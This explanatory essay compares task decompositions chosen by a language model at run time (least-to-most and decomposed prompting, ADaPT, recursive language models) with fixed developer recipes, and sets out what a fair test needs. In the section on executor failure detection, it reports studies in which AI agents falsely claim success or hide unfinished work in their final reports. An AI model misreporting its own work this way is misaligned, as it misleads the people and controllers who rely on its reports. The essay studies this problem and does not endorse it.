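# Task decomposition chosen by language models at run time, compared with fixed recipes

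## What does it mean for a model to choose how a task is split?

Task decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks and combining their results into one answer. The practice is older than language models. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) places its method in a tradition that includes the hierarchical task networks of the 1990s, planning programs that used human-written plan libraries to break a problem into simpler ones. A large language model can carry out subtasks stated in ordinary English and can also propose them. Since about 2022, researchers have built systems in which the model decides some or all of the division during the task, instead of a developer writing it in advance.

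A developer who knows that every input will be a long list can write the split once, test it and reuse it, instead of leaving the choice to the model. It is hard to test whether the model's split does better, because two systems that differ in who chose the split usually differ in several other ways too. Letting the model choose may also reduce predictability, which is how tightly anyone can bound a run's calls, cost, running time and stopping point before it starts. It may also reduce traceability, which is how reliably an outsider can establish which subtask, instruction and result produced each part of the answer. Traceability matters to researchers on AI oversight because they want subtasks that a person can inspect.

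### The parts of such a system

In each call, a language model generates text from the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the window as 272,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 32,000 for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program puts the earlier text into the new call.

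That program is part of the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and further calls. Within the scaffold, the controller is the ordinary code that decides which model call comes next. A planner is a model call that proposes subtasks, and an executor is a model call that carries one out; the same model often plays both parts under different prompts. A subcall is a fresh model call, with its own context, that receives one subtask and returns a result. Subcalls can make subcalls of their own, and the recursion depth is the number of levels that may lie below the first call. (Papers count this differently. Prasad and colleagues number a direct attempt as depth 1, Zhang and colleagues number a run without subcalls as depth 0.)

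Strictly, a decomposition consists of a set of subtasks and a rule for combining their results. In a fixed recipe, a developer writes the steps and control flow before anyone has seen the task. In a model-chosen decomposition, the model decides at run time whether, where or how deeply to split the task. Here, "decides" means only that the model's output determines what the controller does next.

### Six decisions

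Every decomposition settles six matters, and for each of them either a developer settled it beforehand or the model settles it during the run.

- Whether to split at all, or to try the task in one call.
- Where to cut: what the subtasks are and how large.
- How deep to go, that is, whether a subtask may itself be split.
- Who does each part: which model, prompt, tool or piece of ordinary code.
- How to combine the results.
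- When to stop and return an answer.

Words such as "adaptive" and "dynamic" don't show which of these decisions the model makes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, which direct their own process. Its workflows include a pattern in which a central model works out the subtasks from the input and hands them to other models. The developer fixes the sequence of delegation and synthesis, while the model chooses the subtasks, and a two-way label can't express that division.

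*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods more finely, by six criteria: whether planning finishes before execution starts, whether both happen in a single call, whether the subtasks form a chain or a graph, whether the plan is code or prose, whether the subtasks come from a preset list, and whether the executor has tools. Apart from the preset list, these criteria describe the shape of a split rather than who chose it, so a chain of thirty subtasks would get the same classification on most of them whether a developer or a model wrote it.

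The methods in the table below leave different decisions to the model. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) has the model list subproblems and then answer them in order. In *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the model writes one sub-question at a time and names the handler (a specialised prompt or a program) that should answer it. Plan-and-execute systems have the model write a whole plan before they carry out any of it. ADaPT (Prasad and colleagues), the standard case of as-needed decomposition, splits a task only after a direct attempt has failed.

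A recursive language model keeps its input in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), an interactive programming session whose variables persist between the model's turns, and writes code that makes subcalls on pieces of that input. The last row covers orchestrators, which are agents that delegate subtasks, and subagents, which use tools to work on the subtasks they receive. The row's example is *AOrchestra* (2026), whose orchestrator has two actions, delegate and finish. The orchestrator specifies each subagent by an instruction, a context, a set of tools and an underlying model.

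| Method | Whether to split | Where to cut | How deep | Who does each part | How to combine | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Least-to-most prompting | Developer: always | Model, all at once | Developer: one list | Developer: one solving prompt | Developer: earlier answers go into the next prompt | Developer: after the original problem, which comes last |
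| Decomposed prompting | Developer: always | Model, one sub-question at a time | Shared: developer supplies handlers that can split again | Model, from the developer's library | Model, by writing a merging step | Model, by an end marker |
| Plan-and-execute | Developer: always | Model, all at once | Developer: one level | Developer: one executor | Developer: steps in order | Developer: end of the plan |
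| ADaPT | Shared: developer's rule, model's report of failure | Model | Shared: further failures, up to a cap | Developer: one executor | Model picks AND or OR | Shared: model's report of success, plus caps |
| Recursive language model | Model | Model, in code | Model, up to a cap | Shared: model picks code or subcall, developer picks the models | Model, in code | Model, by setting a final answer |
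| Orchestrator with subagents (*AOrchestra*) | Model | Model | Developer: only the orchestrator delegates | Model | Model | Model, by the finish action |

Every method below the first row of the table lets the model decide where to split the task, and this is the only decision they all give it. Least-to-most prompting and plan-and-execute were developed for different tasks but are almost the same in this comparison.

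Even where a cell is marked "Model", the developer can influence the split through advice in the prompt. Least-to-most prompts contain worked examples of how to break a problem down. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues give to GPT-5 suggest looking at the input, working out a chunking strategy and querying a model once per chunk. For Qwen3-Coder, they added a warning to put as much as is reasonable into each subcall.

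### One task, done four ways

Suppose a file holds 3,000 general-knowledge questions, one per line, with no labels. The answer to each falls into one of six categories: a numeric value, an entity, a location, a description or abstract concept, an abbreviation, or a human being. The task is to find the most common category. Keyword search can't do this, because people ask for a location in too many ways. Something has to read and classify each question, and something has to count the results. The example adapts a benchmark task on which Zhang and colleagues describe a run in detail; their version has 3,182 questions and asks which of two categories is more common. Each line also includes a date and a user number. At an assumed 40 tokens per line, the file has 120,000 tokens.

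The direct way to do the task is to give the model the whole file in one call and ask for a category. Qwen3-8B could not do this because the file is nearly four times the size of its context window. The file would fit in GPT-5's window, but GPT-5 would have to classify 3,000 items and keep six tallies in a single pass.

A fixed recipe cuts the file into 30 batches of 100. The controller sends each batch to the model, asks for six counts, adds the counts up in code and returns the largest. It always makes 30 calls, so the developer knows the number before the run. The model classifies the questions but does not choose how the file is split.

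The rule for combining results deserves as much care as the way the task is split. Suppose the developer had asked each call only for the most common category in its batch, then taken a vote. Locations might lead entities 30 to 29 in each of 16 batches, while entities lead 40 to 20 in each of the other 14. Locations would win the vote 16 to 14, which is the wrong answer even though every call was correct, because there are 1,024 entities and only 760 locations in total.

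As-needed splitting starts with the direct call. If the executor reports failure, the controller calls the planner, which might propose three blocks of 1,000 questions and a last step that adds the tallies. The plan must include the addition because ADaPT's AND only requires that every part succeed and does not add numbers. If the second block fails, the planner might split it into four blocks of 250 and a step that adds their tallies. That makes twelve model calls, with two levels of subcalls. The weakness of this method is that it relies on the executor to report its own failure. If the direct call miscounts but the executor reports success, the controller accepts the wrong answer and never splits the task.

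The last way is for the model to write a program after looking at the data. A recursive language model first receives only facts about the file, such as its length and opening characters. It can print a few lines to see the format, then write a loop that sends batches to subcalls and counts the replies in code. Looking first is useful. For example, the file in Zhang and colleagues' run had 3,189 lines for its 3,182 questions because it began with instructions and blank lines. A recipe that split the file by line number without looking would have put those extra lines into its first batch.

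But the model can also make strange choices. In that run it first wrote a function that makes one subcall per question, then a loop over batches of 30 that covers at most the first 1,000 questions. That limit turns the count into an estimate from a sample, and the task had forbidden estimates. A developer's recipe can contain the same mistake, but the mistake would appear in every run, so a tester could find it.

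### What a fair test needs

To show whether the model's choice of split helps, a test must compare two systems that differ only in whether the model chose the split. Both must use the same model and have a matched budget, meaning about the same limit on calls, tokens or dollars.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, criticise earlier comparisons of multi-agent systems for changing the prompts, tools or computing budget along with the architecture, so that nobody could tell which change caused a difference. They keep those three the same and vary only the model and the coordination structure. They study a related question, since a developer picks each architecture before the run, but the same controls apply when comparing task splits chosen by a model with fixed ones.

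Each of these conditions is harder to meet than it sounds. For example, using the "same model" can mean matching more than one model. In their GPT-5 experiments, Zhang and colleagues use GPT-5 for the first call and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for subcalls, so a fixed recipe compared with that system should also send its batches to GPT-5-mini.

Which system uses less of its budget depends on whether the budget counts calls or tokens. If each call carries 200 tokens of instructions, the 30-batch recipe reads 126,000 tokens. A program with one subcall per question reads 720,000, nearly six times as many, and makes a hundred times as many calls. The as-needed run above makes 12 calls, compared with the recipe's 30, but because of its failed attempts it reads 280,000 tokens of questions, more than twice the recipe's total. Systems with the same limit can also use different amounts of it, since a system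 that gives up at its first failed step leaves most of its allowance unused.

Varying only the choice is the hardest condition to meet, because changing one decision tends to change others. Prasad and colleagues rightly give every method the same executor, but they had to write new prompts asking for more detailed plans in their plan-and-execute baseline, since its steps must work without further splitting. Their method and the baseline therefore differ in both when and how finely they split tasks.

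Much of the literature reports a gain over a single call, which is weak evidence that the model's choice of split helped. On the 3,000 questions, the model-written program could beat the direct call for several other reasons: each subcall reads a shorter text, the program may use more computation in all, code adds up the results without losing count, and the prompt included advice on chunking. The 30-batch recipe has the first three advantages without the model choosing anything, so it is the better baseline. If the recipe does as well as the program, the benefit came from splitting the task and not from letting the model choose how to split it.

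A model that chooses its own split may beat a fixed recipe only because the recipe was poorly tuned. For example, a recipe with batches of 100 might lose when one with batches of 30 would have matched the model. For a fair comparison, the developer should be allowed to tune the recipe on separate practice tasks, with about as much effort as went into the model's prompt. Picking the best of many recipes after seeing the test scores would bias the comparison in the recipe's favor.

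If every test item is a list of questions in the same format, one good recipe fits them all and the model has nothing to adapt to. To check for this, a researcher could take the program that the model wrote for one item and run it unchanged on the others. If it does as well as a program written fresh for each item, the model has found a useful recipe, but a developer could now use it as a fixed one. Making the case for choosing at run time requires tasks varied enough that the reused program fails on some of them.

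## What did least-to-most and decomposed prompting leave to the model?

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting to fix a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting. There, a developer puts a few solved examples that show their reasoning into the prompt, and the model reasons in steps before it answers, all in one call. This worked well on problems that resembled the examples but badly on longer or harder ones. Later in 2022, Khot and colleagues published decomposed prompting.

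In both methods, the developer first shows the model worked examples of how to split a problem well, which on some tasks leaves the model very little to choose.

### Least-to-most prompting, step by step

Least-to-most prompting uses two kinds of prompt. The first contains worked examples of splitting problems, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subproblems. The controller adds the original problem to the end of that list. It then builds a solving prompt for each item in order, containing worked examples of solving, the subproblems answered so far with their answers, and the next subproblem. The answer to the last item, which is the original problem, is the final answer. Neither stage involves training.

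One of the test tasks was SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands in a small artificial language into sequences of actions. "Jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over. "Walk opposite right" means two right turns and then a step. Zhou and colleagues print a full run on the command "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right" with code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. In the first call the model listed four subproblems, and five solving calls followed:

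| Call | Subproblem | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | jump left | LEFT + JUMP |
| 3 | jump around left | (LEFT + JUMP) × 4 |
| 4 | jump around left thrice | (LEFT + JUMP) × 4 × 3 |
| 5 | walk opposite right | RIGHT × 2 + WALK |
| 6 | the whole command | (LEFT + JUMP) × 4 × 3 + RIGHT × 2 + WALK |

A script then expands the last line into 27 actions. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model saw the same solving examples but translated the whole command in one call and could drop a factor, as when it translated "run around left thrice" as three repetitions instead of twelve. Least-to-most prompting helps prevent this because the model has to translate "run around left" before it handles "thrice".

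The model decided how many subproblems to list and how to word them. However, one of the eight examples in the prompt showed "look around right thrice and walk" split into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model followed the same pattern with different words.

Last-letter concatenation leaves the model even less choice in how to split the problem. The input is a list of words and the output is their last letters in order, so "worm, jackson, widow, car" gives "mnwr". The worked example splits a list into progressively longer opening segments, and the model adds one letter at each step: "mn", "mnw", "mnwr". Only one split of a given list fits this pattern, and a short loop of code could produce it. Zhou and colleagues report that the model produced the correct split every time, for lists of up to 12 words, so a fixed recipe with that loop would have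 led to the same solving calls and the same score.

### Where the gains were large

The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002 in percent. In the column for least-to-most examples, the first number is how many examples show solving and the second is how many show splitting.

| Test | Chain-of-thought examples | Least-to-most examples | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
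| Last letters, 4 words | 2 | 2 + 1 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 2 | 2 + 1 | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long commands | 14 | 14 + 8 | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| DROP, non-football | 3 | 3 + 5 | 74.77 | 82.45 |
| DROP, football | 3 | 3 + 6 | 59.56 | 73.42 |
| GSM8K, simple prompt | 1 | 1, showing both stages | 60.87 | 62.39 |
| GSM8K, problems of 5 or more steps | 1 | 1, showing both stages | 39.07 | 45.23 |
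| GSM8K, engineered prompts | 4 | 4 + 7 | 68.61 | 68.01 |

Least-to-most prompting helped most on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. In the last-letter task, the examples had two and three words, and its lead over chain-of-thought prompting grew from 10 points at four words to 42 points at twelve. Zhou and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting just needed more examples, but eight examples raised its accuracy on 12-word lists to only 38.4%.

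The least-to-most experiment did not give the two prompting methods equal computation. A 12-word list takes one call with chain-of-thought prompting and twelve with least-to-most prompting, one to split the list and eleven to solve the parts. So we can't separate the effect of splitting the list from the effect of the extra computation.

Least-to-most prompting also became less accurate as lists grew. Splitting a task to make each step easier also adds steps, and any of them can fail. If each solving call fails 2 to 3% of the time, three calls in a row all succeed about 94% of the time and eleven about 74%, which matches the scores in the table. Nearly all the sampled failures on 12-word lists were mistakes in joining letters, such as dropping one.

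On SCAN, least-to-most prompting missed only 13 commands in the test set, none because of a bad split. (The abstract credits the result to "just 14 exemplars", which leaves out the eight splitting examples.) The older code-davinci-001 scored 60.7%, and 7 of the 20 failures that Zhou and colleagues sampled from it involved a bad split. For "run around left twice", it listed "run left" and then "run around left twice", skipped the step between them, and repeated "run left" twice instead of eight times.

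DROP is a reading test, and the questions in the subset used here need arithmetic on numbers in a passage. Zhou and colleagues think least-to-most prompting did well on it because most of the questions are trivial to split into subproblems. Of 20 failures they examined, 13 came from a wrong answer to a subproblem, 4 from a bad split and 3 from errors in the benchmark's answer key. The gain over chain-of-thought prompting on football passages looks larger than it should, because chain-of-thought was a poor baseline there. Prompting with examples that contained no reasoning scored 62.73%, about three points higher than chain-of-thought.

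GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, is the test where splitting a problem takes some thought. With a single two-step example in the prompt, least-to-most prompting gained a point and a half overall. It gained six points on problems of five or more steps but lost two on two-step problems. Zhou and colleagues then wrote better prompts for both least-to-most prompting and the baseline, with several examples from the training set, and the overall gain disappeared. They say this is because few test questions needed more steps than the new examples did.

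Zhou and colleagues also found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had missed if it was given a hand-made split. They give no count, but if this is right, the model had failed because of how it split the problems. This doesn't show that fixed recipes work better, since a person wrote each split after reading the problem. They also point out that a good split of a maths problem contains much of the solution.

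Least-to-most prompting helped most on tasks where a developer could have written the split in advance, and least where choosing the split was the hard part. Its results are therefore good evidence that splitting a task helps, but weak evidence that letting the model choose the split does.

### Decomposed prompting and its handlers

In decomposed prompting, the model writes sub-questions when given a prompt called the decomposer. The controller adds each handler's answer to that prompt, so the model can use the answer when it writes the next sub-question. When the model writes the end marker, the controller returns the latest answer as the result.

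A handler can be an ordinary prompt with its own examples, a piece of code, a search engine, or another decomposer. For example, to take the third letter of every word in a name, the model asks one handler for the words, another for the third letter of each word, and a last one to join the letters. Khot and colleagues found that their model, text-davinci-002, was bad at picking out a letter by position, so they replaced that handler with another decomposer, which numbers the letters and then looks up the one with the right number. The developers added this extra level themselves, before the system was given any test questions.

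A handler can also be the same prompt again, which makes the method recursive. Khot and colleagues used this to reverse lists. Take a list of eight items, A to H:

1. The model numbers the items and counts eight. The worked examples set a minimum length of four for splitting, so it writes out two halves, A–D and E–H.
2. The controller sends each half back to the reversing prompt. Both have four items, so the model splits them again, into AB, CD, EF and GH.
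3. These lists are below the minimum. A chain-of-thought prompt reverses each one directly, giving BA, DC, FE and HG.
4. A joining handler puts each second half in front of its first half, which gives DCBA and HGFE, and then HGFEDCBA.

The developers wrote the recursion rule into the examples, which show where to split the input, when to stop, and how to join the pieces. The model only counts the items, which it can get wrong, and applies the rule.

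The total number of model calls grows in proportion to the list's length, because both halves need reversing. Reversing the list above takes seven calls to the reversing prompt, and a list of 16 would take 15. Khot and colleagues give the number of calls as O(log *n*), but that describes the number of levels, which grows with the logarithm of the length.

### What the decomposed prompting experiments compared

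Khot and colleagues tested list reversal on davinci-001, with three to five items in the example lists and up to ten in the test lists. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting failed on lists longer than the examples, while the recursive version did far better. Writing out the whole recursive procedure as one long chain of thought also failed.

That last comparison is useful because both sides follow the same procedure but differ in whether its parts run in separate prompts. The letter task has a similar control. Its examples had three words and never asked for the third letter, while the tests asked for the third letter in strings of up to five words. Decomposed prompting stayed close to 100%. The written-out chain of thought and a version of least-to-most prompting that Khot and colleagues adapted to the task both fell behind as the strings grew. Separate prompts helped, probably because each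 one can hold several examples of a single small skill. The budgets were again unequal, since the written-out version does everything in one chain.

A smaller experiment in the appendix comes closer to isolating the choice of split. In the standard letter prompt, the model writes a single sub-question with a "for each" marker, and code repeats it for every word. In the alternative, the model writes out every sub-question itself, so it could skip a word or ask about one twice. The two versions scored exactly the same, although with at most five words the model had few opportunities to go wrong.

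For list reversal, Khot and colleagues tried removing one item at a time instead of halving the list. This version was more accurate on the longer lists, which a developer might not have guessed because it uses more levels of recursion. They describe it as needing more calls, but under the rules in their prompts the difference is slight at the lengths they tested. A ten-item list uses the reversing prompt eight times this way and seven times with halving. The developers chose both splits, so the result doesn't show how well a model would choose.

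The largest gains that Khot and colleagues report as numbers came from what was effectively a fixed recipe, and had little to do with choosing how to split a problem. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting with a simple text pattern that looked for the final number after the words "answer is". Decomposed prompting replaced the pattern with a second prompt that read the reasoning and extracted the number, and every problem went through the same two steps. On samples from two sets of maths problems, accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% (GSM8K) and from 78% to 95% (MultiArith).

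### Are these methods adaptive?

These methods are adaptive in that different problems get different subproblems. For this reason, the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) classifies least-to-most prompting under splits made by the model, describing its splits as specific to each question. The survey has a separate category for hybrids, in which people supply an outline and the model fills in the detail. The SCAN and last-letter systems arguably belong there, because their worked examples contain so much of the split.

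Least-to-most prompting fails a stricter test, which is whether the split changes in response to what the system learns along the way. *Reason from Future* (2025) objects that the model writes all the subproblems at the start and never changes them, so they can be wrong or incomplete because they lack information that only appears later. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends generating subproblems during the reasoning where possible, because the right next step may depend on an earlier result.

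Decomposed prompting does better here. When the question is in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured, the first sub-question is which company made it. A search handler returns "Mack Rides", and the next sub-question is which country Mack Rides comes from. The survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) groups decomposed prompting with methods that split a question before any reasoning starts, but that doesn't fit this procedure, because the second sub-question uses the answer to the first.

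Khot and colleagues tested their system on 300 such questions from each of three datasets. It beat a single search on the whole question in every setting except HotpotQA with the Codex model, where the two roughly tied. Part of that gain may come from being able to name Mack Rides in the second search. But the system also searched several times where the baseline searched once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing the second question after the first was answered.

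Neither method checks whether a subtask has failed. If a handler returns a wrong letter, the controller passes it on, and nothing in the procedure leads the model to split that step further. ADaPT, which appeared a year later, splits failed subtasks into smaller ones.

The prompts also don't adapt to a new kind of task. Zhou and colleagues report that a prompt with examples of splitting maths problems doesn't help the model split a common-sense question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" A developer has to write new examples for each domain, and decomposed prompting also needs new handlers. A later variant, dynamic least-to-most prompting, reduces this work by choosing examples to suit each input, but *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* describes it as still drawing them from a fixed pool.

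A developer who writes eight splitting examples for SCAN has already worked out how its commands break down, and could have put that knowledge into a fixed recipe such as a small parser. The model's flexibility is more useful when inputs vary in wording or structure beyond what a parser can handle. Maths problems vary in this way, but the measured gain on them was small.

### Do such prompts still help reasoning models?

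The scores above are dated. They come from models of the GPT-3 generation, most of which had context windows of only about 2,000 tokens. Some of the benefit was already fading at the time. Khot and colleagues used davinci-001 for list reversal because the newer davinci-002 could already solve the task.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, split many problems without any examples in the prompt. There is little evidence on whether an explicit split still helps them. *D-CORE* (2026) describes one case, in which Qwen3-8B used 1,616 tokens of reasoning on a request from a tool-use benchmark. The researchers then prompted the model to split the request into three subtasks and fed these back one at a time. It used 367, 185 and 247 tokens of reasoning on them, or 799 in all, and the combined answer was correct. That total excludes any tokens the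 model used to make the split.

A single case can't show that the method helps on average, and *D-CORE* acknowledges that the splitting doesn't always succeed. To make it more reliable, the researchers gave the model the correct answer and a few worked examples as it split the task. Worked examples were therefore still useful in 2026, at least for a model of this size. The correct answer is available only when preparing training data, so a deployed system couldn't use the same fix.

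Another way to remove the examples is to train a model to split problems. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the splitting model's prompt contains no examples, only an instruction to break the question into sub-questions without solving them. A second model then receives the original question and the full list of sub-questions as guidance. The developer no longer has to demonstrate a split for each task, but the list is still complete before solving starts, as in least-to-most prompting.

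## Is it better to split a task only when the model fails at it?

Least-to-most and decomposed prompting split even tasks that the model could finish in a single call. ADaPT has the model try each task directly first and makes extra calls only for the parts the model fails at.

Prasad and colleagues designed ADaPT for tasks whose difficulty is hard to judge in advance. An agent looking for a mug in an unfamiliar house might find one on the first surface it checks or only after searching every cabinet. A plan written at the start can't suit both cases.

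### The algorithm

ADaPT's executor makes a series of model calls in a loop known as ReAct. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the environment's response and repeats. It stops when it writes "task completed" or "task failed", or when it reaches a limit of 15 or 20 rounds. The controller then works as follows:

1. If the task lies below the maximum depth, return failure.
2. Run the executor on the task. If it reports success, return success.
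3. If it reports failure, ask the planner for a short plan, usually three to five steps joined by AND or OR.
4. Apply this whole procedure to each step, one level deeper.
5. Combine the reports. AND requires every step to succeed. OR requires only one, so the controller skips the remaining alternatives once one has worked.

For the task "put a clean mug on a desk", the executor first tries the whole task and reports failure. The planner then writes three steps: find and take the mug, AND clean it in the sink, AND put it on the desk. The executor tries to find a mug and fails again, so the planner splits that step into looking on the countertop, OR in the cabinet, OR in the drawer. If the countertop is empty and the cabinet contains a mug, the controller never tries the drawer, and the executor cleans the mug and puts it on the desk without further splitting. This takes six runs of the executor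 and two calls to the planner.

The controller is fixed. A developer wrote the five steps above, set the maximum depth and decided what information passes between calls. In the crafting game described below, for example, each executor run receives the current inventory but no explanation of why an earlier run failed. The model supplies the verdicts on success or failure, the steps of each plan and the choice of AND or OR.

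Developers also influence where the splits happen through the examples they write. The planner's prompt contains worked examples of splitting, and the executor's prompt contains examples of basic skills such as cleaning or heating an object. Prasad and colleagues deliberately left "find" out of those skills so that the planner would have to handle it, which partly explains the split in the mug example.

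### How much did it gain?

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 in three environments. ALFWorld is a text-based household game. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that matches a request. They built the third, TextCraft, from Minecraft recipes, in which an item's ingredients may need crafting too. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld (134 games) | WebShop (100 requests) | TextCraft (200 items) |
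|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan-and-execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| ReAct, retrying the whole task | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

(The 71.6 comes from adding the reported lead of 28.3 points to ReAct's score.) Reflexion also retries the whole task, but the model first writes notes on what went wrong.

On WebShop, the fixed plan did much worse than no plan. It even did worse than a naive program that succeeded 24% of the time by typing the request into the search box and buying the first result. Prasad and colleagues note that their executors often bought nothing after an earlier step had failed. When every step of a plan must succeed, the agent has more ways to end up without a purchase. ADaPT's headline gain of 27 points on WebShop is over this poor baseline, and its lead over ReAct is only 12 points.

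Each figure comes from a single run. With 100 requests, ADaPT's nine-point lead over Reflexion on WebShop could easily be due to chance, but its leads over plan-and-execute are too large to be.

The extra model calls don't explain ADaPT's gain either. ADaPT made about as many calls as Reflexion and the simple retries, and beat both in every environment. ReAct and plan-and-execute were allowed a comparable number of calls but often used fewer, because they couldn't recover from a failure partway through.

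It is harder to say which feature of ADaPT helped, because its splits can be almost the same as those of the fixed plan. For the mug task, the plan-and-execute baseline writes five steps at the start: look for the mug on the countertop, in a cabinet or in a drawer, then clean it and put it on the desk. ADaPT differs by trying the whole task first, making several attempts at the parts that fail, and splitting those parts further if necessary. A fixed plan that retries a failed step without splitting it would be a useful control. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from splitting the difficult step and how much from trying it again.

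The value of a fixed plan also depends on the executor. When Prasad and colleagues gave the ALFWorld executor examples matched to each type of task, ReAct scored 56.7%, plan-and-execute 63.4% and ADaPT 79.8%. The fixed plan now beat having no plan, and ADaPT's lead over it fell from 28 points to 16. With an executor that had seen only basic skills, ADaPT raised success on practice games from 3.3% to 41.7%. GPT-4 still gained up to 37 points from as-needed splitting, so a stronger model does not necessarily gain less.

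The best evidence that ADaPT adapts to the task comes from the depth of its splits. Success rose in all three environments as Prasad and colleagues raised the maximum depth from one to two and then to three. On TextCraft, they kept the cap at four and compared recipes of different depths:

| Recipe depth | ReAct success (%) | ADaPT success (%) | Average depth ADaPT used when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
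| 2 | 26.9 | 78.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 38.7 | 2.8 |

The system split tasks further when it needed to, without being told how deeply each crafting recipe was nested. However, the prompt lists the crafting commands, so a program could have worked out most of the nesting before the run. A developer could probably have written a fixed recipe for splitting TextCraft tasks, but this would be harder for searching an unfamiliar house.

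Prasad and colleagues also claim that ADaPT helps more on WebShop when each search page shows ten products instead of three, because its gain over ReAct rises from 20 points to 22.5. They measured this on 40 practice requests, so the 2.5-point difference is one request.

### Can the executor tell that it has failed?

The main text of the ADaPT paper describes the executor's verdicts as close to the true results, but an appendix shows that this holds in only two of the three environments. The success rate according to the model was slightly above the real one on ALFWorld and TextCraft, but more than 30 points too high on WebShop. Failure is easier to miss on WebShop because a product can match a request in part, whereas an item is either in the inventory or not. The appendix compares only the results for whole tasks, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the verdicts on individual steps, which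 determine where ADaPT splits.

A false "completed" does harm when it is reported for a single step of a plan, as well as for the whole task. In an OR plan, it makes the controller skip alternatives that might have worked. In an AND plan, the next step starts from a bad state. For example, the executor might pick up a cup and report that it has found the mug. It would then clean the cup and put it on the desk, reporting success at every step. A false "failed" is usually less harmful, since it mostly wastes calls, though it can also make the agent repeat an action.

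Splitting a task only after a failure can't help when the executor reports that failure as a success, and this limits the overall success rate. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the direct attempt succeeds, and *f* the share of failed attempts that the executor reports as successes. A share (1 − *p*) × *f* of all tasks then ends wrongly without reaching the planner, so the success rate can't exceed 1 − (1 − *p*) × *f*, even if every later split is perfect. If the direct attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the maximum success rate is 93% when the executor misreports a tenth of its failures and about 48% when it misreports three quarters of them.

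Later measurements of *f* are discouraging. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models on simulated customer-service tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the runs that failed. Across all the tasks, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so training a model to reason doesn't reliably fix the problem.

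Advani also looked at older agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. Two of the four agent designs, including a ReAct agent, reported success every time they finished, even when they had failed. ADaPT would almost never split a task if its executor behaved this way. The other two designs sometimes reported failure, but they still reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they gave a status.

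Models released in 2026 have the same weakness. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A controller that splits a task only when the agent admits failure would have split it in only about a fifth of the incomplete runs.

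That figure may be too pessimistic for ADaPT. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to be long and demanding, and they judged written reports. An executor that has to choose between "completed" and "failed" after a short subtask might be more accurate. But in a separate experiment, they told some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents and told others not to. Delegation raised the share of runs that covered every file, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. For a task that requires going through everything, this is a reason to split from the start instead of waiting for the agent to notice it has missed something.

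Advani found that having another model check the result works badly. He tried five judge models with several prompts on the customer-service runs and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident.

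Checking the state of the environment is a more promising way to detect failure. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated user could verify the outcome independently, models claimed success in only 3% of failures. Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one set of tasks that may differ in other ways. The robot experiments in *From Language to Action* (2026) also use the simulator's record of the world to determine success, because the models sometimes counted failures as successes.

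Ordinary code can do some of the checking. In *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), each model call must return output in a declared format. If the output doesn't match, the controller repairs that subtask without rerunning the others. This catches malformed answers, but a wrong answer in the right format can still pass.

In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check actions before the agent takes them. They collect failed actions from 50 training tasks, have a model turn the reasons for failure into Python checks, and discard any check that would have blocked an action that worked. The checks stop the agent from attempting impossible actions, but they can't show that it has finished the task.

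### Deciding before the attempt

A system can decide whether to split a task before trying it, so that it doesn't depend on reports of failure. In *ROMA* (2026), the Atomizer component judges whether each task is simple enough to execute directly. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, computes a complexity score and splits the task if the score reaches a threshold. Both can split a task without first spending compute on a failed attempt, but they have to estimate its difficulty without the evidence that an attempt would provide.

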